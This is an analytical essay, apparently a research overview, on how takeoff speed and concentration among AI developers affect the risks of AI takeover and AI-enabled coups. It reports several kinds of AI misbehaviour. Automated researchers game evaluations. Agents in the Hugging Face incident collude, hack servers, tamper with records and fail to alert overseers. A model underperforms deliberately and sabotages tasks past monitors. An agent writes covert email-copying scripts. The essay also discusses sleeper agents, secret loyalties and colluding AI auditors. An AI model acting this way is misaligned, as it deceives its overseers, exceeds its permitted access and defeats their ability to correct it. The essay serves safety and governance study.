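For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its advantage may have been luck. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not change their performance.

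The experiment most relevant to a takeoff used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could align a far more capable successor, because the weaker and stronger models had similar capabilities and the early version had already received some alignment training.

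Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported was one of these cheats. They caution that a system that tried harder to avoid detection might manipulate the evaluation itself.

The automated researchers in the study worked only on faults that people already knew how to measure, though Anthropic's blog presents it under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Some dangerous faults may have no test yet, or may appear only when a model works independently for days. If each experiment took a week instead of half an hour, five automated researchers would need about seven months to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities.

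AI might also help develop better tests. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of this work, though the plan is complicated because they might be deceiving their developers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that human approval is a good enough guide to whether the tests are right. The disagreement is about whether AI can do the safety research that people cannot easily check. AI's success on known faults does not settle this, although it could free human researchers to work on harder ones.

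### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large set of hacking tests in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack that gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly looking for information that would help them deceive the automated system grading their work.

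The agents knew they were exceeding their assignment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board took part.

This is strong evidence that copies of one developer's models can cooperate on a goal the developer did not intend. Nearly all the agents came from two OpenAI models, about 95 per cent from an unreleased research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. The case also shows why having many AI monitors may provide little protection if they tend to side with the systems they monitor. A separate study, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that teams of AI agents were more effective than single agents but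 less aligned.

The investigators faced the same difficulty in working out what had happened. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An equally capable model from another developer might have provided a more independent check.

People also reacted slowly compared with the agents. More than 50 agents joined the discussion within hours of the first message. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. If AI research were moving much faster, an eight-day delay could span several important decisions about which systems to train or deploy.

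The evidence for takeover is much weaker. The agents had a narrow goal, and many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. OpenAI had turned off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the tests. The agents tampered with some records of their actions, but Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, notes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One agent declined to damage Hugging Face's systems on ethical grounds, though it kept using the access it had gained. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour.

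Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless considers the incident a major warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she says she personally feels it is "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She is judging how far the agents' behaviour has progressed, not the probability of takeover. She thinks that agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months. They could then recruit more capable successors, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. If governments and armies came to depend on that company's AI, the agents might be able to seize power.

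These later steps are speculative. Commenters asked how the agents would gain physical power so soon, and whether they were simply trying too hard to complete a task. OpenAI likewise described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of the tests. But a system that doesn't want power for its own sake can still cause a takeover if gaining control helps it achieve some other goal. The incident makes the early part of Cotra's route more credible, because the agents cooperated and concealed some of their actions, but it provides no example of AI controlling the training of its successors or keeping power after people tried to remove it.

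The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls such events a significant loss of control. Someone can accept that description and still doubt that AI would take over, since people can lose control of a system and later regain it.

### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers often look for misalignment in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This can reveal a harmful plan early enough to stop it, if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that this monitoring worked less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers asked it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

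The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes an OpenAI employee who was "deeply worried" by the trend. If it continues, researchers could lose one of their best ways of detecting misalignment just as AI takes over more of their work.

These findings mostly concern what Astra can do when testers tell it to hide, and they do not show that it hides harmful plans in ordinary use. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. If the monitors relied on what the model wrote, some of that fall could be because its reasoning revealed less. A fall in warnings based on its actions would be harder to explain this way. A model can be both better behaved and harder to check, which makes the average user safer but developers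 less likely to catch a rare but catastrophic failure.

Training can also introduce new problems while correcting old ones. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected training against malicious instructions had contributed to the behaviour.

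### Takeover without a sudden jump

An AI takeover could happen without an intelligence explosion or a single leader. Takeover scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, how many systems are involved and why those systems stop serving people. In gradual scenarios, companies and governments give AI more and more responsibility because it performs well, until they can no longer take back control.

Christiano describes a scenario in which AI pursues targets that are easy to measure but only roughly match what people want. A company might train its systems to increase reported profits, and a police force might train its own to reduce recorded crime. At first, both targets would encourage useful work. As the systems became more capable, they might find it easier to manipulate the figures or the people who set the targets. People could notice the problem and still be unable to fix it, because the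 economy would depend on the systems causing it.

In a related scenario, one AI runs a factory and another audits it. The two could collude to produce a clean report. If people discovered this, they might add more sensors or inspect the factory for longer, but the AIs could learn to misbehave only where nobody was looking. Eventually the AIs might seize the sensors and prevent people from correcting the readings.

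Christiano also describes systems that seek influence and cooperate with people because cooperation is the best way to get it. Such systems could spread through companies, governments and armies over many years. A war or another crisis might then give many of them an opportunity to stop obeying at once. This scenario is more likely to involve open violence, because the systems no longer need to make the results look good to their overseers.

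Slow progress gives people more opportunity to prevent all of these outcomes, especially if small accidents reveal the danger early. But systems that can plan far ahead may behave well until they are strong enough to resist correction. Developers who fix only the visible symptoms may unintentionally train their systems to hide the cause. A series of accidents could also weaken the institutions that need to respond.

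The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a lot of evidence because they were trying to fool an automated grader rather than human investigators. Cotra is not sure people will get another warning this clear, because future agents may be better at hiding what they did and companies may fix the problems they find only superficially.

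## How speed and a single leader affect the risk of a coup

Anyone who wants to seize a country normally needs thousands of others to cooperate. Soldiers have to join the coup or stay in their barracks, officials have to run the new government, and everyone else has to keep going to work. According to Forethought, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

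Coup plotters do not need the support of most of the army. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why in episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most support whoever they think will win. If a tenth of the army appears to have everyone's backing, the rest may go along with it, even if most of them prefer the old government, because nobody can safely find out what the others think. A successful coup may not last, though. After one in Ghana, the new rulers became so unpopular throughout society that they handed power back to a more democratic government.

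A head of state can also stage an "executive coup" by removing the checks on their own power one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. This kind of coup also requires many helpers, and the leader has to give them a justification they can accept.

AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Plotters would not have to persuade robot soldiers or AI officials trained to obey. After the coup, the new rulers could replace workers and civil servants, whose cooperation Ghana's rulers had lacked, with AI. Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced AI capabilities. Takeoff speed and the size of the leading AI project's lead matter much more for exclusive access than for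 a loyal workforce.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

A leader could demand loyal AI openly. A president might argue that military AI has to obey the commander-in-chief, and the chief executive of an AI company might argue that the AI systems that work as its engineers will be more productive if they follow every legal instruction. Those systems would then also follow legal but dangerous instructions, possibly including an order to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the chief executive.

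Existing law may not forbid a robot army that obeys only the president. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control over the army, but he is not confident that it rules out such an army, because its text does not address robots. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for checking that the instructions are legal. If an army removed the operators without changing how the AI is designed, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

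Davidson thinks it would be enough for a coup if 10 per cent of the robots obeyed the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers who want to avoid a robot civil war might program military AI to stand down whenever the law is unclear, but this rule would help a plotter who controlled only a minority of the robots.

Civilian AI could help an executive coup in less visible ways. Governments rarely use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI officials, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences and put far more people under surveillance. If the state also drew most of its income from taxing AI companies, its leaders would depend less on the prosperity of ordinary citizens. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue become less accountable.

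This kind of coup doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single leading company. The AI has to be good enough to replace soldiers and officials, but it could reach that level after decades of gradual progress. An army could buy robots from five competing suppliers and still have all the robots obey the president. Davidson believes a head of state could stage such a coup without superhuman strategic advice, because the strategy is obvious. He considers China and Russia especially vulnerable, since their leaders have already removed many of the checks that a democratic leader would have to overcome.

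Fast progress still adds to the risk of a coup. If military technology improved dramatically within a few months, governments would feel pressure to deploy it before anyone had settled whose orders it should follow. Slower progress would give legislatures and courts time to write rules, although it would also give a patient leader time to appoint people who would weaken them.

### Secret loyalties

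Forethought thinks that senior executives of AI companies are most likely to create secret loyalties. Today they would need help from technical staff, who might object or tell others. If AI did the research, an executive could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of AI, which could pass it on to later ones. By the time an army bought AI from the company, the loyalty might be several generations old, and the systems could have put great effort into passing the army's tests.

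Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, their deception was basic and easy to detect. Better AI will improve both the deception and the tests for it, so whether auditors find a hidden loyalty depends partly on who has the better AI. Auditors with systems as capable as the company's would have a reasonable chance of finding it. If the company were far ahead, outside auditors might miss it, and an internal audit would be unreliable because the AI doing it might share that loyalty.

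A company without a lead in capability could still hide a model's loyalty from auditors. Even auditors with excellent AI could fail to detect it if the company denied them access to the model's internal workings or its training data.

The pace of progress also affects how long plotters must keep a model's loyalty secret. Davidson points out that if someone keeps a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose its loyalty. In a slow takeoff, the plotters would have to evade years of improving tests and prevent staff from finding suspicious records, while in a fast one they might succeed within months of creating the loyalty, before better tests existed.

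Davidson describes another obstacle to secret loyalties that would remain at any takeoff speed. An army would probably run its weapons with hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than with one company's general-purpose model. A secretly loyal AI would have to design these systems so that its hidden master could control enough of them. Military reviewers, who already look for foreign sabotage, might notice. Davidson thinks this task could be impossible. A head of state who gives orders openly does not face the same technical problem, so secret loyalties are mainly useful to people outside the chain of command.

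### Exclusive access

If a president, the opposition, the courts and the press all had equally good AI, each could use it to anticipate and resist the others. Exclusive access would give one side better advice on persuasion, strategy, law and hacking. This risk depends most directly on a gap in AI capabilities, which can exist between people within one company as well as between companies.

Access to better AI might not be enough by itself for a coup. Davidson expects its most obvious use would be to help the plotter get loyal systems into the government and army, through political manoeuvring or secret loyalties. Otherwise, the plotter would have to build a private military force before the state could react, which would take much more advanced AI. He also expects AI to improve at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because developers cannot quickly check whether a political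 plan would have worked. A company could therefore have an enormous lead in software research before its AI was much help with a coup.

#### Fewer leading projects

Forethought gives three reasons to expect fewer leading projects in future. First, training a model is increasingly expensive but serving each additional customer is cheap, which favours a few very large firms. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Second, automated research could let the first company to achieve it increase its lead over competitors. Third, a government could merge its country's AI companies into one project for security reasons, and a US congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

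Only the second of these reasons requires fast progress. A government merger could create a lead of many years even if AI improved slowly. Once ahead, a project could protect its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging its competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. This shows that the field was already small, but three companies that keep overtaking one another are far from a monopoly. The short leads of 2026 are also evidence that rising costs have not yet created a monopoly.

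#### Fewer people within each project

A company can restrict access to its most capable AI to a few people even if its rivals have equally capable systems. Many employees of AI companies can use internal models with few safeguards months before the public gets a more restricted version. As models become more dangerous, companies are likely to limit what ordinary staff can do with them. A chief executive could demand an exemption by arguing that monitoring wastes time or creates legal risks, and a head of state could demand one for national security. Once AI had replaced most of the researchers, the company would have little practical reason to give anyone else access.

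Suppose that two companies are equally advanced and that the executives of each use new models two months before anyone else. At today's pace, their AI is two months of progress ahead of the best available to their staff, the government and the public. If progress were ten times faster, the same two-month delay would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. With two companies competing, two groups of executives would have the best AI instead of one, but everyone else would be just as far behind.

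Outsiders might not know about the gap. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what it must report. If a model were secretly loyal to a company's executives, they could also instruct it to do badly in tests so that inspectors would underestimate its capabilities.

### Why a sole project is more dangerous

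Forethought expects a sole leading project to raise the risk of a coup significantly, though a coup could also happen without one. One reason for the higher risk is that nobody else would have comparable AI to check the project's AI for secret loyalties. The project would also have less reason to share its best models, because it would not have to compete for customers. The government and army would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their AI systems at once.

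Davidson knows of no case in which a weapons manufacturer used its own products to overthrow its government. He thinks this is partly because manufacturers do not command the soldiers who use their weapons, and partly because there are many suppliers, who would have to conspire with one another. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a sole AI project would not have to conspire with other companies.

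A single project could have advantages, however, such as more time for safety work and better protection against theft. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a very carefully designed central project could even reduce the risk of a coup below its present level, because little now constrains the companies or a government that demands unrestricted AI from them. He thinks several well-regulated projects would be safer still. But regulation can also lead to centralisation. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse poorly designed rules to slow down every company except a favourite.

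### Restricted models in 2026

AI companies have begun to restrict access to their most capable models, as Forethought expected. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never published a model's safety documentation without also selling access to it. Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations. It later extended the project to about 150 more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, access to a successor, Mythos 5.1, also remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

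OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

These restrictions are a reasonable safety measure. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that access went first to companies critical to the internet and to people who maintain widely used open-source software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. They might not have long, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Better defences would also make it harder for plotters to hack the systems that a government relies on during a crisis.

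The same restrictions distribute power unequally. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Anthropic seems to have behaved responsibly but objects that one private company decided which infrastructure deserved protection and whom to trust, using its own criteria and without any agreed public framework. As access became more valuable, states would see it as a matter of sovereignty, and plotters would have more reason to infiltrate or pressure the company that controlled it.

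The case supports part of Forethought's argument, since it shows that a company will withhold a powerful model for good reasons and that outsiders then depend on its decisions. But Glasswing has grown to about 200 organisations, including competitors such as Google, and Anthropic's own staff could use the model too, so access was far from exclusive to a handful of people or to executives. The restrictions would look more worrying in a fast takeoff, when a monopoly of 6 to 12 months would mean a much larger capability gap.

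The US government also acted as a gatekeeper. Anthropic at one point made Mythos 5 unavailable, and it restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government had approved this and lifted export controls. A government with this power can restrain a reckless company, but the power could also help a head of state decide who gets the best AI, and a head of state might gain exclusive access this way without building any models.

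*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* also warns that once rivals and open models can match Mythos, smaller groups with less expertise could disrupt important computer systems at a politically decisive moment. The post describes this as a near-term threat, but disrupting systems is not the same as taking control. Plotters could stage a coup by hacking an army's robots, a route the post takes from Forethought, but only after armies have deployed large numbers of fully autonomous weapons.

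### Would the state, staff or AI systems stop a coup?

A company that tried to seize power would have to overcome the state's army and police. Davidson thinks a government could gain a lot of control over a company's AI if it tried, because it has a monopoly on force and a powerful security apparatus. The state's power makes a corporate coup harder, particularly if the company needs time to build weapons or factories. But it doesn't protect against a coup by the head of state, and a government that takes over a company's AI to prevent a corporate coup could make it easier for the head of state to seize power.

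Employees are another obstacle to a coup. If the managers of an AI company asked their staff to keep one secret, Davidson expects somebody would talk. Researchers also move between companies and take their knowledge with them, which helps keep any one company from getting too far ahead. These protections last only while companies need human researchers. They might last for decades in a slow takeoff, but rapid automation of research could remove them before anyone had created a substitute.

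Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Forethought recommends this, along with a general rule that AI should obey the law, but it acknowledges several weaknesses:

- Many steps towards a coup, such as lobbying, look like ordinary politics when an AI system sees only one of them.
- The law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims that the other is acting illegally.
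- Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have few safeguards, for research and testing.

In the discussion under Forethought's summary of the report, one commenter asked why companies should make helpful-only models at all. Someone who replied accepted that they might not have to, and suggested that they could remove a model's safeguards only when a particular test required it, then delete that version.

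Strict obedience to the law could also cause problems. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that a country that automates its army is deciding in advance, perhaps without noticing, which side the army will take in such a conflict. He suggested that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, the judges could order the army to put them in power.

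Legislatures and courts could also use AI to resist a power-hungry president. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches and give citizens access to systems that can detect and document abuses. This would work best against a president whose main advantage was better advice, and less well against one who already commanded a loyal robot army. Davidson notes that opponents could use their own AI for analysis but could not install it in robots the government controls.

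A leader powerful enough to stage a coup might be able to cancel the safeguards against it. Forethought concedes that this is a real risk but still expects safeguards to help. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of oversight. Some leaders may try to seize power only if it looks easy, so even a safeguard that a determined plotter could defeat might prevent many attempts. Few people know in advance who would be in a position to seize power, so even the powerful have a reason to support limits on one another.

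That argument is optimistic about leaders who already expect to win. Another commenter on the summary described a "cynical world" in which such leaders respond to the threat of a coup by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. This would make a coup by someone else less likely, but it would also make it easier for the leaders to stage one themselves.

### Safeguards against coups

The most direct remedy for exclusive access is to share it, but publishing every capability would also help terrorists and hostile states. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different capabilities.

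| Capability | Who should have access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | A limited group, with oversight from several government bodies | Wide access would be dangerous, but so would control by one person |
| Hacking | At first, people who secure critical systems, under close monitoring | Defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers can exploit them |
| AI research | Company staff and outside auditors | A small group could otherwise create secret loyalties that nobody else can detect |
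| Political strategy and general office work | The public if possible, or else staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Sharing is mostly beneficial and stops one side from having all the best advice |

Glasswing roughly follows the rule for hacking, but few outsiders have the access that Forethought wants for AI research. An auditor looking for secret loyalties would need to examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. Companies could make a loyalty harder to insert by dividing model development between teams and requiring several people to review the code. They could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal any later tampering. These measures must apply to the most senior executives, who are the most likely culprits and usually have the authority to grant exceptions.

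Davidson thinks two independent developers would provide many of the benefits of a larger number. Each could audit the other's models, and an army could have one company's AI operate a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. Even if both systems had secret loyalties, they might serve different people. The protection would be weaker if one official had influence over both companies, or if one company's AI had helped to build the other's.

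A second supplier does not help if both companies train their systems to obey the same president. To prevent that, Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through many human officers, each in charge of a few weapons, or large operations could require approval from several senior officials. A more speculative proposal would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens.

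These rules would be useful at any takeoff speed, but they have to be in force before AI can meaningfully help plotters. Legislatures often take years to agree on far less contentious changes, and in a fast takeoff AI could go within one parliamentary session from being little help with a coup to being able to replace an army's weapons designers.

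## What slow progress shared among many developers changes

Slow progress gives people time to notice that an AI system has gone wrong and to correct it before they depend on its successor. It also gives legislatures the years they usually need to decide whose orders a robot army should follow. If several developers have comparable AI, a misaligned system faces others as capable as itself, and an executive who wants to seize power faces rivals who can expose and resist the plot. The strongest claim for slow, shared progress is that it reduces both dangers, so society would not have to accept a higher risk of a coup to lower the risk of a takeover.

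In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord made an early version of this argument. They called a takeoff fast if it lasted days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasted years or decades. Safety researchers cannot yet know what form the most dangerous AI will take, so some of their work may prove useless. In a slow takeoff they could study systems similar to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, as it has with climate change, and could lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

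Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave more developers near the front, because companies would license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether a multipolar world would be better overall, but they saw two advantages. The existing balance of power would last longer, and the world would be less exposed to a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop obeying.

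They concluded that people should generally push for a slow takeoff, possibly even if doing so makes AI less safe in other respects. For example, AI modelled on the brain might be harder to understand than other designs, but it might also be worse at improving itself, so they suggested that it could be the better choice. This example exposes a weakness in the argument, because extra years are worth less if researchers spend them studying a system they cannot understand.

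### How slowly AI spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly researchers invent new methods. Companies first have to turn a method into a product, and then people have to change how they work. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

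AI spreads particularly slowly in high-stakes uses. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still use decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests do not reveal. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

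Adoption figures can look high or low depending on what they count. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor put the resulting gain in labour productivity at less than one percentage point. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also differ from forecasts of how widely it will be used. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Question wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, which explains only a small part of the 69-year gap.

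The usage figures are old, and averages for the whole economy are weak evidence about adoption in the places where someone could seize power. AI already writes most of the code inside the leading AI companies, and a software intelligence explosion requires only that these companies use their own product. If the rest of the world adopts AI slowly, courts, opposition parties and armies will have less AI of their own to resist with. Slow adoption by an army is more reassuring, because nobody can turn robots against a government before the army has bought them. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't forecast how long that protection will last.

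*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. Electricity took decades to spread, but it could never have let a government do without officials and soldiers.

### Four combinations of speed and leadership

The ratings in the table are rough judgements of how the four cases compare with one another. Nobody has measured these risks.

| Case | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of coup |
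|---|---|---|
| Fast, with one leader | High | High |
| Fast, with several leaders | High | Medium, mainly from heads of state |
| Slow, with one government project | Medium | High |
| Slow, with several leaders | Low for a sudden takeover, higher for a gradual one | Low for company executives, higher for heads of state |

Suppose one company automates its research in January and by December has systems many years ahead of anyone else's. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how such a project could become the world's government in practice, by automating most of the economy, building an army and disarming other powers. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. The head of state would then be in charge of the systems, but if they were misaligned, the change of owner would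 do little to prevent an AI takeover.

In a fast race between near-equals, two companies automate their research within two weeks of each other. Neither can stop for long to investigate a suspicious result, so the risk of AI takeover stays high. A coup would be harder for one company's executives because the government and the other company have comparable AI, but the president might be able to command both companies.

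Slow progress offers little protection against a coup if the same people control the only advanced AI throughout. A single government project might develop its capabilities over 15 years, with no close competitor and plenty of time for safety research, but nobody outside would have AI good enough to check its work. A president would have years to appoint loyal managers and replace officers with machines, although voters would also have several chances to remove that president, which a fast takeoff might not allow.

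In the most favourable case, developers in several countries stay within a few months of one another for 20 years. Armies and ministries buy from more than one of them. Weak systems cause small accidents, and developers learn from these before they build strong ones. The main danger of a coup comes from heads of state, who can order every supplier to make its systems obey them.

### Whether rivals would stop a misaligned system

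A second developer can stop the first one's rogue system, but it can also create one of its own. Suppose each of two developers independently has a 5 per cent chance of unknowingly building a system that tries to take over. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent. If a rival with well-behaved AI stops the attempt half the time, and nobody stops it when both systems are misaligned, the risk of takeover falls back to 5 per cent, the same as with a single developer. Rivals must therefore stop more than half of the attempts they face to make the world safer. If racing raises each developer's chance of building such a system to 10 per cent, they must stop almost four in five.

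Nobody knows how often rivals would succeed. They would do worse if systems from different companies had the same faults, which can happen without any contact between the developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with Sydney, and these ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

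AI systems can share a personality without sharing a plan. The agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face attack came almost entirely from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether systems with different owners would cooperate. Such systems might still do so if each had goals that people would try to correct. They might agree to divide control among themselves because a fight would harm them all. In that case, having several developers would offer little protection, and a group of AI systems would take over together.

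Competition may also lead developers to neglect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem and that regulation ended them in industries such as meatpacking and aviation. In self-driving cars, Cruise deployed its vehicles more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But customers and regulators can see car crashes, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation has worked less well for social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product. A misaligned system that hid its aims would be even harder to regulate, because it might cause no visible harm until it was too late.

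*AI centralization and the One Ring* mainly warns against a single project, but it also concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards. Shared progress is therefore safest when developers compete on products while following common, enforceable safety rules.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system plotting against them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because economies and governments need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Governments need people to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders. If AI did the work, companies and governments would have less reason to serve the public, even if every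 AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Competition drives this process, so having many developers could make it worse. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose business to one whose AI decides in seconds. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence and economic planning may fear falling behind one that hands these jobs to AI. Each step can look sensible to the people taking it, and those who refuse risk being replaced.

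In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are prosperous but have little influence over what the economy produces or what their governments do. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities.

Remedies can move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Giving voters more power over the state would help, unless AI-generated propaganda had already changed what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem early, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

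Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They expect companies to keep people in control because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes, and they predict that people will spend a growing share of their work supervising it. They do not expect people to approve every action, since the approvals would become a formality or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. Market pressure should correct mistakes that cost the owner money, but it does much less to prevent AI that serves its owner well from making everyone else unnecessary.

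*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters who were losing their jobs might restrict AI before they lost the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to resist by using their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The outcome would depend on whether people organised before that influence became too strong, and slow progress would give them more time.

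### Seizures of control and other harms

A president could use the same gradual process to stage a coup, even with many competing suppliers. AI that obeyed the president could replace tax officials in one year, police analysts in the next and soldiers ten years later. Kulveit and colleagues note that even dictators have needed people to staff their security forces and have been restrained by the threat of an uprising. Automated surveillance and policing could remove both limits.

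A world with many AI powers also has more potential wars, since five powers form ten pairs that could fight and two powers form only one. If their strength is nearly equal, a small advance by one may tempt another to attack before falling behind. Such a war could kill far more people than a coup would, even if it gave no one lasting control.

Wider access to AI also helps criminals and terrorists. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. They doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities secret for more than a few months. They recommend using any time gained this way to strengthen defences, for example by finding flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use and by screening orders for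 synthetic biological materials.

These outcomes differ in who has control at the end and whether others can take it back.

| What happens | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|
| A president fills the army with obedient AI and stays in office after losing an election | Coup |
| AI systems with different owners seize control together and keep it | AI takeover |
| People try to take decisions back from AI systems and permanently fail | AI takeover, even if no system planned it |
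| People lose income and influence but can still reverse the change | Other harm |
| AI-armed states fight a war that leaves none of them dominant | Other harm |
| A small group releases an engineered disease | Other harm |

A war or an epidemic could give a leader an excuse to claim emergency powers, and people who have lost their economic influence would be less able to resist a coup. A policy that reduces the risk of a sudden takeover but makes war more likely may therefore save fewer lives, and prevent fewer seizures of power, than it first appears.

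### One Western project or several

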